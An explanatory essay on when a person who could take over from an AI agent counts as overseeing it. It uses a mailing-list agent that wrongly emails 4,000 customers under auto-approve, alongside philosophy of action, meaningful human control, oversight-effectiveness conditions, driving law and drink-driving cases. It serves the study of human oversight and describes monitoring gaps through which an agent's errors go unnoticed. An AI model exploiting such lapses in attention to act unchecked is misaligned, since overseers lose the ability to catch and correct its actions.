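# When a human counts as overseeing an AI agent they could take over from

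## What is being asked when a person could take over but has not?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code, browsing websites, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. Agents make mistakes, some serious and hard to undo. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person follows what the agent does and steps in when it goes wrong.

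A person can oversee an agent by having it ask permission before every action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. The paper also lists monitoring and reviewing finished work in batches as oversight methods. So a person may start an agent, keep the power to stop it, and turn to something else. They may still be overseeing it, or they may have left it to run alone. From outside, the two cases look the same because the person does nothing in either.

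Here, the overseer is the person responsible for noticing an agent's errors and acting on them. A person is on standby when they could take over from the agent but are not currently directing it. A takeover happens when the person stops the agent or does the task in its place. Access means having working controls for stopping, correcting or replacing the agent, and permission to use them. Standby describes only a person's position, so even someone asleep can be on standby. The dispute is over whether the person on standby is also the overseer.

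### The mailing list

At 09:00 a person starts an agent to clean a customer mailing list. The agent drafts a plan and the person approves it. At 09:04 they correct a step. At 09:10 they switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking them to approve each action. They glance at the log now and then until 09:20, then join a video call on the same computer. The stop button is one click away, and they mean to keep an eye on the agent. At 09:31 the agent wrongly emails 4,000 customers, which takes 40 seconds. The person looks back at 09:45.

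Who was overseeing the agent at 09:31?

There is a decent case that the person was overseeing the agent. They started it, approved its plan, had corrected it less than half an hour before, could have stopped it with a click, and intended to watch. Nobody else had the job. But one could also reasonably say that nobody was overseeing it, because the person had last looked at the log eleven minutes earlier, and the sending ended more than thirteen minutes before they looked again.

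Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a secretary agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. They worry mostly about slow drift. Each meeting the agent declines is defensible on its own, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. In the mailing list example, things go wrong in one abrupt act, so it is easier to ask what the person was doing at the time.

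### Directing, overseeing and answering for an agent

Part of the difficulty is that "in charge of the agent" can mean that a person directs it, oversees it, or is responsible for what it does. In ordinary life all three are often true of the same person, but with an agent that can change within an hour.

Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control, which Baum and colleagues draw on, helps separate the first two. Sheridan gave the human supervisor of an automated process five functions: planning the task, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Planning and teaching are ways of directing, while monitoring and intervening are what people usually mean by oversight. The person with the mailing list planned and taught at 09:00, intervened at 09:04 and presumably learned something at 09:45. They monitored less after 09:10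 and had stopped, or nearly stopped, by 09:20.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task layer, where people use an AI system to get something done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. In the paper's medical example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. One person can have a role in both layers, and people who run agents usually do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent blurs the line between user and overseer when it asks its user for approval, because the same person wants the task finished and has to judge whether each step is safe.

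Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that someone whose click the process needs in order to continue is, to that extent, a component of the process. Clicking "approve" on everything without judgment does not make a person an overseer. Their definition requires an overseer to be systematically prepared for the job and "in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene" so as to reduce the risks substantially.

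Gaube and colleagues set a stricter condition. They say oversight is deliberate, which they take to require that an organisation designate and train the overseer. If so, the mailing-list example may have no overseer at any time, even at 09:04, because nobody appointed one. The condition seems reasonable for a hospital but too strict for somebody running an agent at their own desk, since even a person who read every line of the log would not count as overseeing.

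Responsibility is also distinct from oversight. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite that happened while they were asleep and not supervising the dog. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that a person who delegates work to an agent has a duty beforehand to set suitable limits and to inspect the results, and must answer afterwards for harm even if they were not at fault and did not foresee or control the particular message that caused it. On this account, the person could owe 4,000 customers an explanation whether or not they were overseeing the agent at 09:31.

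Some researchers connect responsibility and oversight more closely. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions for the role. According to the seminar, effectiveness depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Langer and Sterz's position is compatible with that of Baum and colleagues if Baum and colleagues use "responsible" in the weaker sense of owing an account, while Langer and Sterz tie it to control and knowledge. But then "they were responsible" is poor evidence that anyone was overseeing, unless the speaker explains which sense they mean. Gaube and colleagues warn against organisations giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent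 it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of these matters runs on a metaphor. The "loop" is probably the control loop of engineering, in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it, and senses again. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" in a 1972 American patent on automated aircraft control. They also found that specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, disagreed about what the loop was. Their definitions for drivers rest on physical control of the vehicle and on monitoring:

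- In the loop: the driver has physical control of the vehicle and is monitoring the driving situation.
- On the loop: the driver has given up physical control but is still monitoring.
- Out of the loop: the driver is not monitoring, whether or not they have physical control.

The last definition includes a driver who has both hands on the wheel but is daydreaming. The "driving situation" can include what the automated system is doing, as well as the road. Monitoring requires the driver to understand how the situation will develop, not just to look in the right direction. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as ranges on a continuum, which suits someone who glances at a log for ten minutes.

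They also distinguish a driver who supervises from one who need only be receptive, meaning able to notice and answer an alert without monitoring the driving. Car makers build for both, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places them at different levels. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person is still driving and "must constantly supervise", in the words of a chart from PAVE (2026), a campaign for public education about automated vehicles. At Level 3, the car does all the driving within its limits, and the person must be available to take over on request, according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

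The vocabulary's meaning shifted when it moved to AI. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses become training material. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives the current usage for coding agents. A person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs. A person on the loop watches a dashboard or waits for alerts, and steps in only when something unusual happens. When the person is out of the loop, the agent works by itself with occasional guidance. Human approval appeared in 36 percent of the published loop specifications in that study, mostly where actions were destructive, financial, external or in live systems.

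Baum and Laux distinguish the roles by the human's causal effect on the output rather than by their position. A human is in the loop if there can be no output without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, change or override its output. On an older scale of automation levels, this boundary falls between two adjacent levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and the next where it gives the human a limited time to veto. The causal test is clear and useful, but it shows little about attention. Someone who watches closely and rightly leaves the agent alone makes no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux acknowledge this and add that such watching makes up much of effective oversight.

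The same person therefore gets different labels under the two definitions. At 09:31 the mailing-list user could have halted the agent, so on the causal test they were arguably on the loop. By the drivers' definition they were out of it, unless partly watching the log during a call counts as monitoring. Anyone who reports only that "a human was on the loop" has told us that someone could have stopped the agent, not whether they were monitoring it.

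### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale, with five levels. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which developers design it to operate without user involvement, and name each level after the role left to the user. Their example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, which the same agent, with the same tools, could handle at any level.

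| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and leads the work; the agent helps on demand | Full control of the workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise, preferences and feedback | Can pause the agent and ask for changes; may be unable to take over the work directly |
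| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, clears blockages, signs off consequential actions | Can approve or refuse, and can choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log | Emergency off-switch only |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scheme to grade the risk of agents that companies build for internal use. The scheme shows clearly how the means of takeover shrink from role to role. A collaborator can pick up the work where the agent left it, whereas an observer can only shut everything down. In the mailing-list example, the person starts close to the consultant role. Auto-approve moves them most of the way to observer, though with better controls than a true observer would have.

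The scale, though, describes an agent's design, so a collaborator who has gone to lunch is still using a Level 2 agent. A more active role also doesn't guarantee a better view of the risk. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent later calls a tool. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists rubber-stamping among the open questions for approvers. It also proposes testing agents with a "standby user", who helps when the agent asks, to find the least involvement with which the agent succeeds. The standby user's job is to help complete the task, which is different from catching mistakes the agent makes confidently.

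### Three reasons to want an answer

People ask whether someone was overseeing for different reasons, and it is not obvious that one test can serve them all.

Someone who wants to prevent harm needs to know whether a person would have caught the error in time. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that standard the 40 seconds after 09:31 are what count. The review at 09:45 could still do some good, but the emails have gone by then. Baum and Laux would class a periodic review of this kind as asynchronous, because it corrects what the system does next and cannot change the decision already made.

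Blame works differently, because it depends partly on what the person ought to have been doing. A night guard who falls asleep can be blamed because he is still the guard. If oversight ended when attention lapsed, nobody could neglect it, since they would stop being the overseer just before the neglect began. But the duty cannot last forever merely because a person once pressed "start". *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) identifies an open research problem in deciding when the duties to monitor, intervene, compensate and remediate should pass from one party to another.

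A company or regulator may also want to measure how much agent activity people really supervise, and an agent's settings are a weak guide to this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration suggests. It recommends evidence including how long reviewers take to approve, how often they edit or reject, and whether they notice materially wrong proposals that testers insert, which the testers block before they take effect.

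Such counts can differ widely, as they do in the mailing list case. The person had access for all 45 minutes between 09:00 and 09:45 and was looking at the agent's work, at least on and off, for 20 of them. The agent had to ask before acting for only 10. A firm could report any of these figures as supervised time, but only the 45-minute figure includes 09:31.

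## When is a person on standby in control at all?

The person with the mailing list did nothing at 09:31. If they were overseeing the agent at that moment, it must be possible to control something without doing anything to it. Philosophers of action have argued about this for decades, and one of their main examples is a car rolling down a hill.

### The coasting driver

The car example comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *The Problem of Action* (1978), in which he tried to explain what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. Frankfurt thought the difference is whether the person is guiding the movement while it goes on. The usual answer is that a movement is an action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, caused it. He rejected that answer because it depends on what happened before the movement rather than during it. When the light fades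 and someone's pupils widen, the movement has a purpose, but the person isn't guiding it, so it isn't something they do.

Guiding needn't involve any activity. A driver coasting downhill might be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. Frankfurt says the driver still guides the car because he meets two conditions. He is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and "in a position to do so more or less effectively". Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, calls guidance a passive form of control. He adds that a theory of action needs a passive form, because explaining action in terms of control would be circular if control were itself something people do.

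On Frankfurt's test, someone who would step in if the agent went wrong, and could do so effectively, is in control of it even if they never need to intervene. This is about the strongest argument anyone could make for counting a person on standby as in control.

Alfred Mele offered a counterexample to each condition, and *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter 2023), a student paper for Mele's course, describes both. In one, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he ever decided to intervene, but he never decides to, so the demon does nothing. Mele thinks the driver's coasting is still an action, though he was in no position to intervene. In the other, a reckless driver has resolved to keep coasting no matter what. Mele thinks his coasting is an action too, though he was not prepared to intervene.

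Both verdicts are plausible as answers to whether coasting is something the driver does. But neither driver seems to be supervising the descent. The demon makes one driver's brakes useless, and the reckless driver could brake but does not intend to. A passenger would want to know either fact, and would not be reassured to hear that the coasting counted as an action.

Carter defends a view close to Frankfurt's by counting a driver as prepared to intervene if he is able to. Mele's more demanding reading of "prepared" requires a relevant mental state, such as an intention to intervene if necessary. Carter imagines that the reckless driver, now suicidal, rolls towards a cliff until he sees his family in the road and brakes. On Carter's reading, the driver was prepared to intervene even before he saw them, because he was able to brake.

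The thin reading treats being ready to intervene as the same thing as being in a position to intervene, so Frankfurt's two conditions become one. It would also make a user who has resolved to let an agent finish, whatever happens, just as ready as one who is watching for trouble. The thick reading seems better for oversight. Still, Carter's example is a reminder that people abandon such resolutions if they see what is at stake.

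Frankfurt's own driver presumably does see what the car is doing, since he couldn't be satisfied with its speed and direction without noticing them. So the example includes some knowledge that the two conditions don't mention. Being ready to intervene "if necessary" is little use to someone who can't tell when it is necessary. Watching isn't always enough, though, since attentive drivers in experiments have still crashed.

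### Does Black guide what Jones does?

Nine years before the coasting driver example, Frankfurt (1969) described another man who stands by and does nothing. The example appears in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, which argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, which in later retellings is killing Smith. Black would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits to see what Jones is about to decide, which he can judge very well. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him do it, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

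Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. As Frankfurt points out, everything happened just as it would have if Black had not been there.

Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that Frankfurt cannot keep both his coasting driver example and his Black example. The Black example works only if Jones kills Smith whether or not Black steps in, since otherwise Jones could avoid killing him. But if Jones is about to do something else and Black takes direct control of his brain, Jones can no longer prevent, adjust or stop what his body is doing. He isn't guiding it, so by Frankfurt's own later account the killing is not his action. Di Nucci concludes that Jones would then have avoided killing Smith, even though Smith dies by his hands, so the example doesn't show that someone can be responsible without being able to avoid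 what they did.

One reply is that Black might intervene more gently, like someone who grabs the steering wheel just long enough to make the driver take an exit. Di Nucci answers that Jones was heading somewhere else and would turn back as soon as he had the wheel again. Black would have to keep grabbing it, which amounts to taking over.

The argument is strong against the version in which Black manipulates Jones's brain. It is weaker against the version in which Black threatens him, because a man who kills under threat still guides his own hands. But he could also defy the threat, and Frankfurt introduced Black to avoid that objection. So Jones most clearly acts in the version where he also most clearly has an alternative. Di Nucci seems right that this is a real tension.

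A remark in one of Di Nucci's footnotes matters more for a person on standby. He says that, on the guidance view, Black seems to take part even when he never intervenes, because he can still intervene in what Jones does, correct it or inhibit it. Black is certainly prepared to intervene and is in an excellent position to do so, so if anything he meets Frankfurt's two conditions better than the driver does. Everything would have gone the same way without Black, but the car would also have rolled down the same stretch of hill without the driver, so if Black's idleness means that he isn't guiding anything, the driver isn't either.

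The difference is that Jones is already guiding his own act, while the car has no one but the driver to guide it. A driving instructor with their own brake pedal might get through a whole lesson without touching it. We would naturally say that the learner did the driving and the instructor supervised it, and the supervising consisted largely in being ready and in a position to brake. Black's relation to Jones is similar, because he oversees Jones's decision without being the one who acts on it. So when two parties could be acting, Frankfurt's two conditions are a poor test of whose action it is, but a rather better test of who is supervising.

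An AI agent is more like Jones than like the car, because it selects its own next steps. Comparing a silent overseer to the coasting driver therefore makes the overseer seem better placed to intervene than they are. The driver can easily stay ready because they can see a bend in the road coming. Black may have a warning too, since Frankfurt supposes that Jones's face might always have twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. People who run agents seldom have such a sign. An agent's log can look much the same whether its next step is deleting a duplicate or emailing 4,000 customers, so it may take real work to know when to intervene.

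The cases also differ over blame. If Black does nothing, Jones alone is responsible, but few people would be satisfied with blaming only the software for the 4,000 emails.

The driver's inaction also differs from the mailing-list user's. Frankfurt's driver has looked at how things are going and is satisfied, whereas the user had no opinion about the emails at 09:31. Di Nucci suggests that coasting might be an omission, borrowing Carolina Sartorio's argument about a bystander who fails to save a drowning child. On Sartorio's account, the bystander fails to jump in because he omitted to form an intention to jump, not because of anything he did intend. That account fits the mailing-list user quite well.

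### Control with nobody at the controls

Frankfurt's conditions apply to a person at a particular time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask instead what a whole arrangement of people and machines must be like for humans to control it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep it but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first observe that being present isn't enough. Someone whose whole job is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

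Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. In that theory, people have "guidance control" over an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. These conditions differ from Frankfurt's conditions for "guidance", despite the similar name. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism, and arrive at two conditions that they call tracking and tracing.

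Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. A good record doesn't establish tracking, because tracking depends on what the system would have done if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it was detecting the snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, an agent that has never emailed the wrong customers might have been relying on something that only happened to match the right ones.

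The reasons a system tracks can be those of its user, its designers, or the legislators who made the rules it follows. They can also be bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what the commander wanted, the tracking condition is met and the commander is culpable.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and with what effects, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

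Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls. Suppose a company has an agent that removes duplicates every night from a copy of its customer list. The agent can't send messages, and it leaves doubtful entries alone, as the company wants. The engineer who set it up knows its weaknesses and accepts that she will answer for its mistakes. Tracking and tracing both seem to hold even at three in the morning, when she and everyone else who could stop the agent are asleep.

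Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so meeting both does not prove that the company is in control. But they accept that a system can be under control without anyone controlling it directly. They reject the view that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and allow that a future weapon might be under meaningful human control with no operator involved at that stage. They doubt that present military procedures would achieve this, because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough or feel responsible for the results. Their civilian example is a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. People might still keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio had argued earlier that a lack of direct and conscious control is no reason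 in principle to fear a machine, and that the hard part is working out how far people can safely delegate. Whether rules set in advance can count as oversight matters most when one person has many agents.

Conversely, tracing can be unsatisfied even when plenty of people are involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The same split could occur with the mailing list if the developer knew that the agent sometimes sent messages nobody had asked for, but the user who had taken on the job of watching it did not.

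Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 with a safety driver on board. He argues that arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible would not achieve tracing. The person needs suitable training, and the system has to make it feasible for them to act on their responsibility.

Kozlovski also raises a new difficulty, which is that the reasons on either side sometimes don't add up to a single best course of action. For example, there may be no correct answer to whether an agent tidying a mailing list should remove a customer who once spent a great deal but has not replied for three years. Telling the agent to respond to the relevant reasons then doesn't determine what it should do. Kozlovski thinks this is a problem for tracing as well as tracking. It is a difficulty for standby too,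 because the agent will choose one way or the other, and a person who is merely able to stop it has not made the choice.

Oversight therefore needs its own test, separate from meaningful human control. The sleeping engineer's agent may well be under human control, but it would be strange to say that she is overseeing it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what an individual needs in order to do that. An action that would avert the harm must be available to them, they must be able to carry it out, they must know that the risk is imminent and which action would help, and they must want to prevent the harm. The table applies these four conditions to the mailing-list user.

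| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail | The user at 09:31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work | Present: the stop button was one click away, though the sending took only 40 seconds |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help | The overseer doesn't understand what the system is doing | Missing: they had last looked eleven minutes earlier |
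| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course and follow it through | Severe lack of sleep, drugs, a seizure, or work so dull that anyone's mind would wander | Probably present: they were awake and free to look, though busy with a call |
| Fitting intentions | An intention to reduce risk, with due weight for other interests | A racist overseer of university admissions marks down applicants of colour | Present: they meant to keep an eye on the agent |

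Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is effective at oversight if and only if they meet all four conditions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and calling someone effective means that they are effective enough for the context. Even a split-second reaction can count as a real decision, such as when an overseer sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a separate condition because it works through the other four, by making a person more likely to know what is going on and to use their power well.

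They then argue that a person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. Adding fitting intentions to both sides of this equivalence gives the formula that Langer and Sterz later presented, that effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The step is valid, but it depends entirely on the definition of responsibility, and there are good reasons to doubt that definition. One is Frankfurt's case of Jones, who could not have decided against killing Smith because Black would have prevented it. Jones therefore lacks self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it, so on their definition he isn't responsible, but Frankfurt's point was that he is. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer argued that one can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control, even if one thinks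 that responsibility is incompatible with determinism. Sterz and colleagues say that they mean self-control in the sense of Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. But as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that theory, it doesn't require people to be able to bring about an alternative, only that the mechanism they actually act on be suitably sensitive to reasons.

An overseer is effective only if they could have done something other than let the agent carry on. If Frankfurt is right, responsibility has no such requirement, so a person could be responsible for what an agent does without being an effective overseer.

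Suppose an overseer, like the drunk driver, starts a shift impaired, having stayed up all night, then nods off and misses an error. They had no self-control at that moment, so by the definition they were not responsible for reducing the risk then. Most people would blame them anyway, and tracing explains why. Sterz and colleagues could reply that the overseer was responsible earlier, when deciding not to sleep. That is a fair reply, but it means somebody can be responsible for a failure of oversight without having been an effective overseer when it happened, and in this case bad intentions don't explain the difference.

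Sterz and colleagues say that overseers have sufficient knowledge if they know enough to achieve their objectives. That is true, but it means we often can't tell whether someone knew enough without first knowing whether they could have prevented the harm. Sterz and colleagues defend leaving "sufficient" vague because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they leave open how effective an overseer must be.

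The four conditions are still useful as a checklist. An organisation that wants to find out why its overseers keep missing errors could sensibly start by asking about their power, knowledge, self-control and intentions. The doubts are about equating these conditions with responsibility, and the checklist doesn't depend on that.

### Overseeing badly and not overseeing

Sterz and colleagues warn against using the four conditions to decide whether a person is overseeing at all, saying that their paper is "less helpful in assessing whether something is human oversight". Their working definition of oversight is much looser than their definition of effectiveness. It covers the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically one with the authority to influence its operation or effects.

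Whether someone is overseeing is a separate question from whether they are doing it well. A lifeguard who keeps watching the wrong end of the pool is still guarding it, though badly, while one who has gone home isn't guarding it at all. If oversight had to be effective to count, a company whose overseers missed every error could truthfully report that its oversight had never failed. If having the title were enough, the lifeguard who went home would still count as guarding the pool.

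A reasonable guess is that a person goes from overseeing badly to not overseeing at all when one of the conditions is entirely absent, not just weak. This works fairly well for three of the conditions. Someone isn't overseeing an agent if they can't affect it or its results in any way, even by alerting somebody else. Nor are they overseeing it if they don't know it's running and no alert could reach them, however good their controls are. Someone having a seizure isn't overseeing it either, though they may resume afterwards.

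Fitting intentions don't follow the pattern, because a person can apparently oversee a system without them. The racist in the admissions office has power over the system, understands it and interferes with it on purpose. Sterz and colleagues say that this oversight is ineffective in the relevant respects, which seems right and implies that the racist is still overseeing the system. If an applicant sued, "nobody was overseeing the system" would be a strange defence. A user who has resolved to let an agent finish no matter what may have benign intentions, but they are not prepared to intervene for any reason, so it is hard to see what their oversight would consist in. Overseeing therefore probably requires Frankfurt's readiness, understood in Mele's thick way, but not good intentions, though these make the oversight better.

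This minimum has no sharp boundary, because power and knowledge both come in degrees. At 09:15 the mailing-list user was glancing at the log now and then, so they were overseeing the agent, but badly. By 09:31 they still had the stop button and still meant well, but they no longer knew what the agent was doing. Whether they were still overseeing it, even very badly, depends on whether anything, such as a warning on the screen, would have got their attention during the call.

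## Is access to the controls enough?

At 09:31 the mailing-list user was busy with a call but could have stopped the agent with one click. Under the simplest test of oversight, anyone with access to an agent's controls is overseeing it, whether or not they are watching.

This access test has three advantages. Access is easy to check, because an auditor can read the list of accounts that may stop the agent and test the stop button in a trial run, whereas nobody can look up afterwards how closely someone was paying attention. The test is also hard for an individual to evade, since a person who ignored an agent for an hour can't claim that they stopped being its overseer by doing so. Finally, attention can lapse from one second to the next, but a permission lasts until someone withdraws it, so the agent always has an overseer as long as somebody holds that permission.

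### The person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which sets up a legal scheme for self-driving vehicles, defines a standby role largely by access to the controls. Under section 46, the "user-in-charge" is someone in an authorised self-driving vehicle who is in position to control its motion but isn't doing so, while a self-driving feature designed to have such a user is switched on. The section doesn't require that person to be alert or to watch the road, so on its wording alone, someone dozing in the driver's seat might qualify.

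Section 53 of the Act makes access compulsory in most cases. It makes it an offence to use a vehicle, or to cause or permit its use, on a road or in another public place when nobody is controlling it or in position to control it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. A vehicle may travel with nobody in position to control it only if it is using a feature authorised for that purpose and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

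None of this was in force on 11 June 2026, when the official text still marked sections 46 to 54 as prospective. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft when the government published its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) that month. A permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services started in May, according to *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, but much of the Act still depended on further regulations. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, another law firm, CMS, expected full implementation in the second half of 2027. So the courts haven't yet decided whether someone who is asleep is "in position".

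Section 46 doesn't make the user-in-charge an overseer, although it looks like a legal version of the access test. The Act defines "overseen" only for journeys with no user-in-charge, and it does so by duties. A licensed operator oversees such a journey if regulations impose requirements on the operator for that journey, and those regulations must be intended to give the operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The user-in-charge has no comparable responsibility for detecting problems while the car drives itself.

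The Act can require so little of this person because it requires so much of the car. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be capable of travelling safely and legally while nobody monitors it with a view to stepping in immediately. If it has to be able to issue a transition demand, the government must set requirements aimed at making the demand perceptible, giving the person long enough to respond, and having the vehicle cope safely if they don't. No regulator has checked the mailing-list agent in this way, so anyone who cites section 46 to show that its user was doing enough is leaving out the safety requirements that justify the person's limited role.

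The Act also shows a gap in the access test. A user-in-charge can climb into the back seat, and under a pure access test they would stop counting as the driver as soon as they left the controls. Section 49 continues to treat them as the driver until somebody else takes their place or takes control, or the self-driving feature turns off.

### Asleep in the emergency lane

American drink-driving law is an older source of hard cases. In 1950 Arizona extended its ban on driving drunk to cover being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk. The legislature didn't define the phrase, so courts had to decide whether it covered drunk people asleep in their cars.

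One of them was a Mr Love, whose case the Arizona Supreme Court decided in *State v. Love* (1995). Justice Zlaket wrote the majority opinion. At about 8:30 one morning in 1992, an officer found Love's car in the emergency lane of a highway with its engine running. Love was asleep, with his legs under the steering wheel and his head near the passenger door. The officer tried to wake him by calling through the open windows, sounding the siren and shaking him. When Love woke, he sat up and reached for the gearshift.

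The lower courts had been applying a simple rule, under which a drunk person was in control unless they had pulled completely off the road and turned off the ignition. Zlaket thought this too mechanical and told courts to weigh all the circumstances. He suggested these factors:

- whether the engine or ignition was on, and where the key was
- where in the vehicle the person was, in what position, and whether they were awake
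- whether the headlights, heater or air conditioner were on, and whether the windows were open
- where the vehicle had stopped, and whether the driver had chosen to pull off the road
- the time of day and the weather
- any explanation the defence offered

The list isn't complete, and no single factor is decisive. The factors are meant to help a court decide whether someone was only sheltering in a car or was a threat to the public because they controlled it or were about to.

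A sleeping person may therefore be in control or not, depending on the circumstances. In a 1954 case, the court held that a man asleep at the wheel in a traffic lane with the engine running was in control. In 1983 it held that a man unconscious in the emergency lane was not, because he had pulled over and turned off the engine before passing out. The judges also thought it reasonable to let drunk drivers stop and sleep without fear of arrest. But Zlaket pointed out that restarting the engine takes only an instant, so a person behind the wheel with the engine off may be about as dangerous as one with it running.

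He was just as unhappy with how the simple rule had treated a man who left a party one February night, walked to his parked car, started the engine for warmth and fell asleep. Nobody disputed that the man hadn't driven and didn't intend to, but an appeal court reinstated his conviction because the engine was on. In *State v. Love*, the court ordered a new trial. Moeller, dissenting, thought a man whose first impulse on waking was to put the car in gear was plainly an extreme danger.

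The same court later held that having a car available is not enough. In *State of Arizona v. Vincent Zaragoza* (Ryan, 2009), police had found a very drunk man in the driver's seat, with one hand on the wheel and the other putting the key in the ignition. He said he had only wanted to sleep, open a window and listen to the radio. An appeal court had overturned his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury to consider his "potential use" of the car. The appeal court worried that this wording would cover the many impaired adults who have a car within reach and sensibly leave it alone. Ryan restored the conviction because the jury also had to find a real danger at the time, but he recommended the words "current or imminent control" for future trials. He also held that the defendant's purpose was irrelevant. The New Mexico jury instruction *Actual physical control; defined*, by contrast,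 requires proof that the person intended to drive.

These cases don't support counting a sleeping overseer, even if Love was in control of his car while unconscious. A drunk person's access to a car is dangerous because they might use it, whereas an overseer's access to an agent is useful only if they would use it when something went wrong. The chance that Love might wake at any moment and drive off was a good reason to arrest him. Given what it took to wake him, it would have been a very bad reason to trust him to supervise anything.

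The cases do support the more modest point that being at the controls matters less if the controls don't work. In a case before the Arizona Court of Appeals (2001), police had found a man named Barraza with his car's hood up, and he presented evidence that a mechanical fault made the car impossible to drive. If that was right, it is hard to see how his holding the key could have been dangerous. Similarly, a stop button that isn't connected to anything gives no access, however prominent it is on the screen.

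### What access to an agent includes

The person in the driver's seat of an ordinary car can steer, brake and see the road. With a software agent, one person may be able to direct it, another to stop it, and another to see what it is doing.

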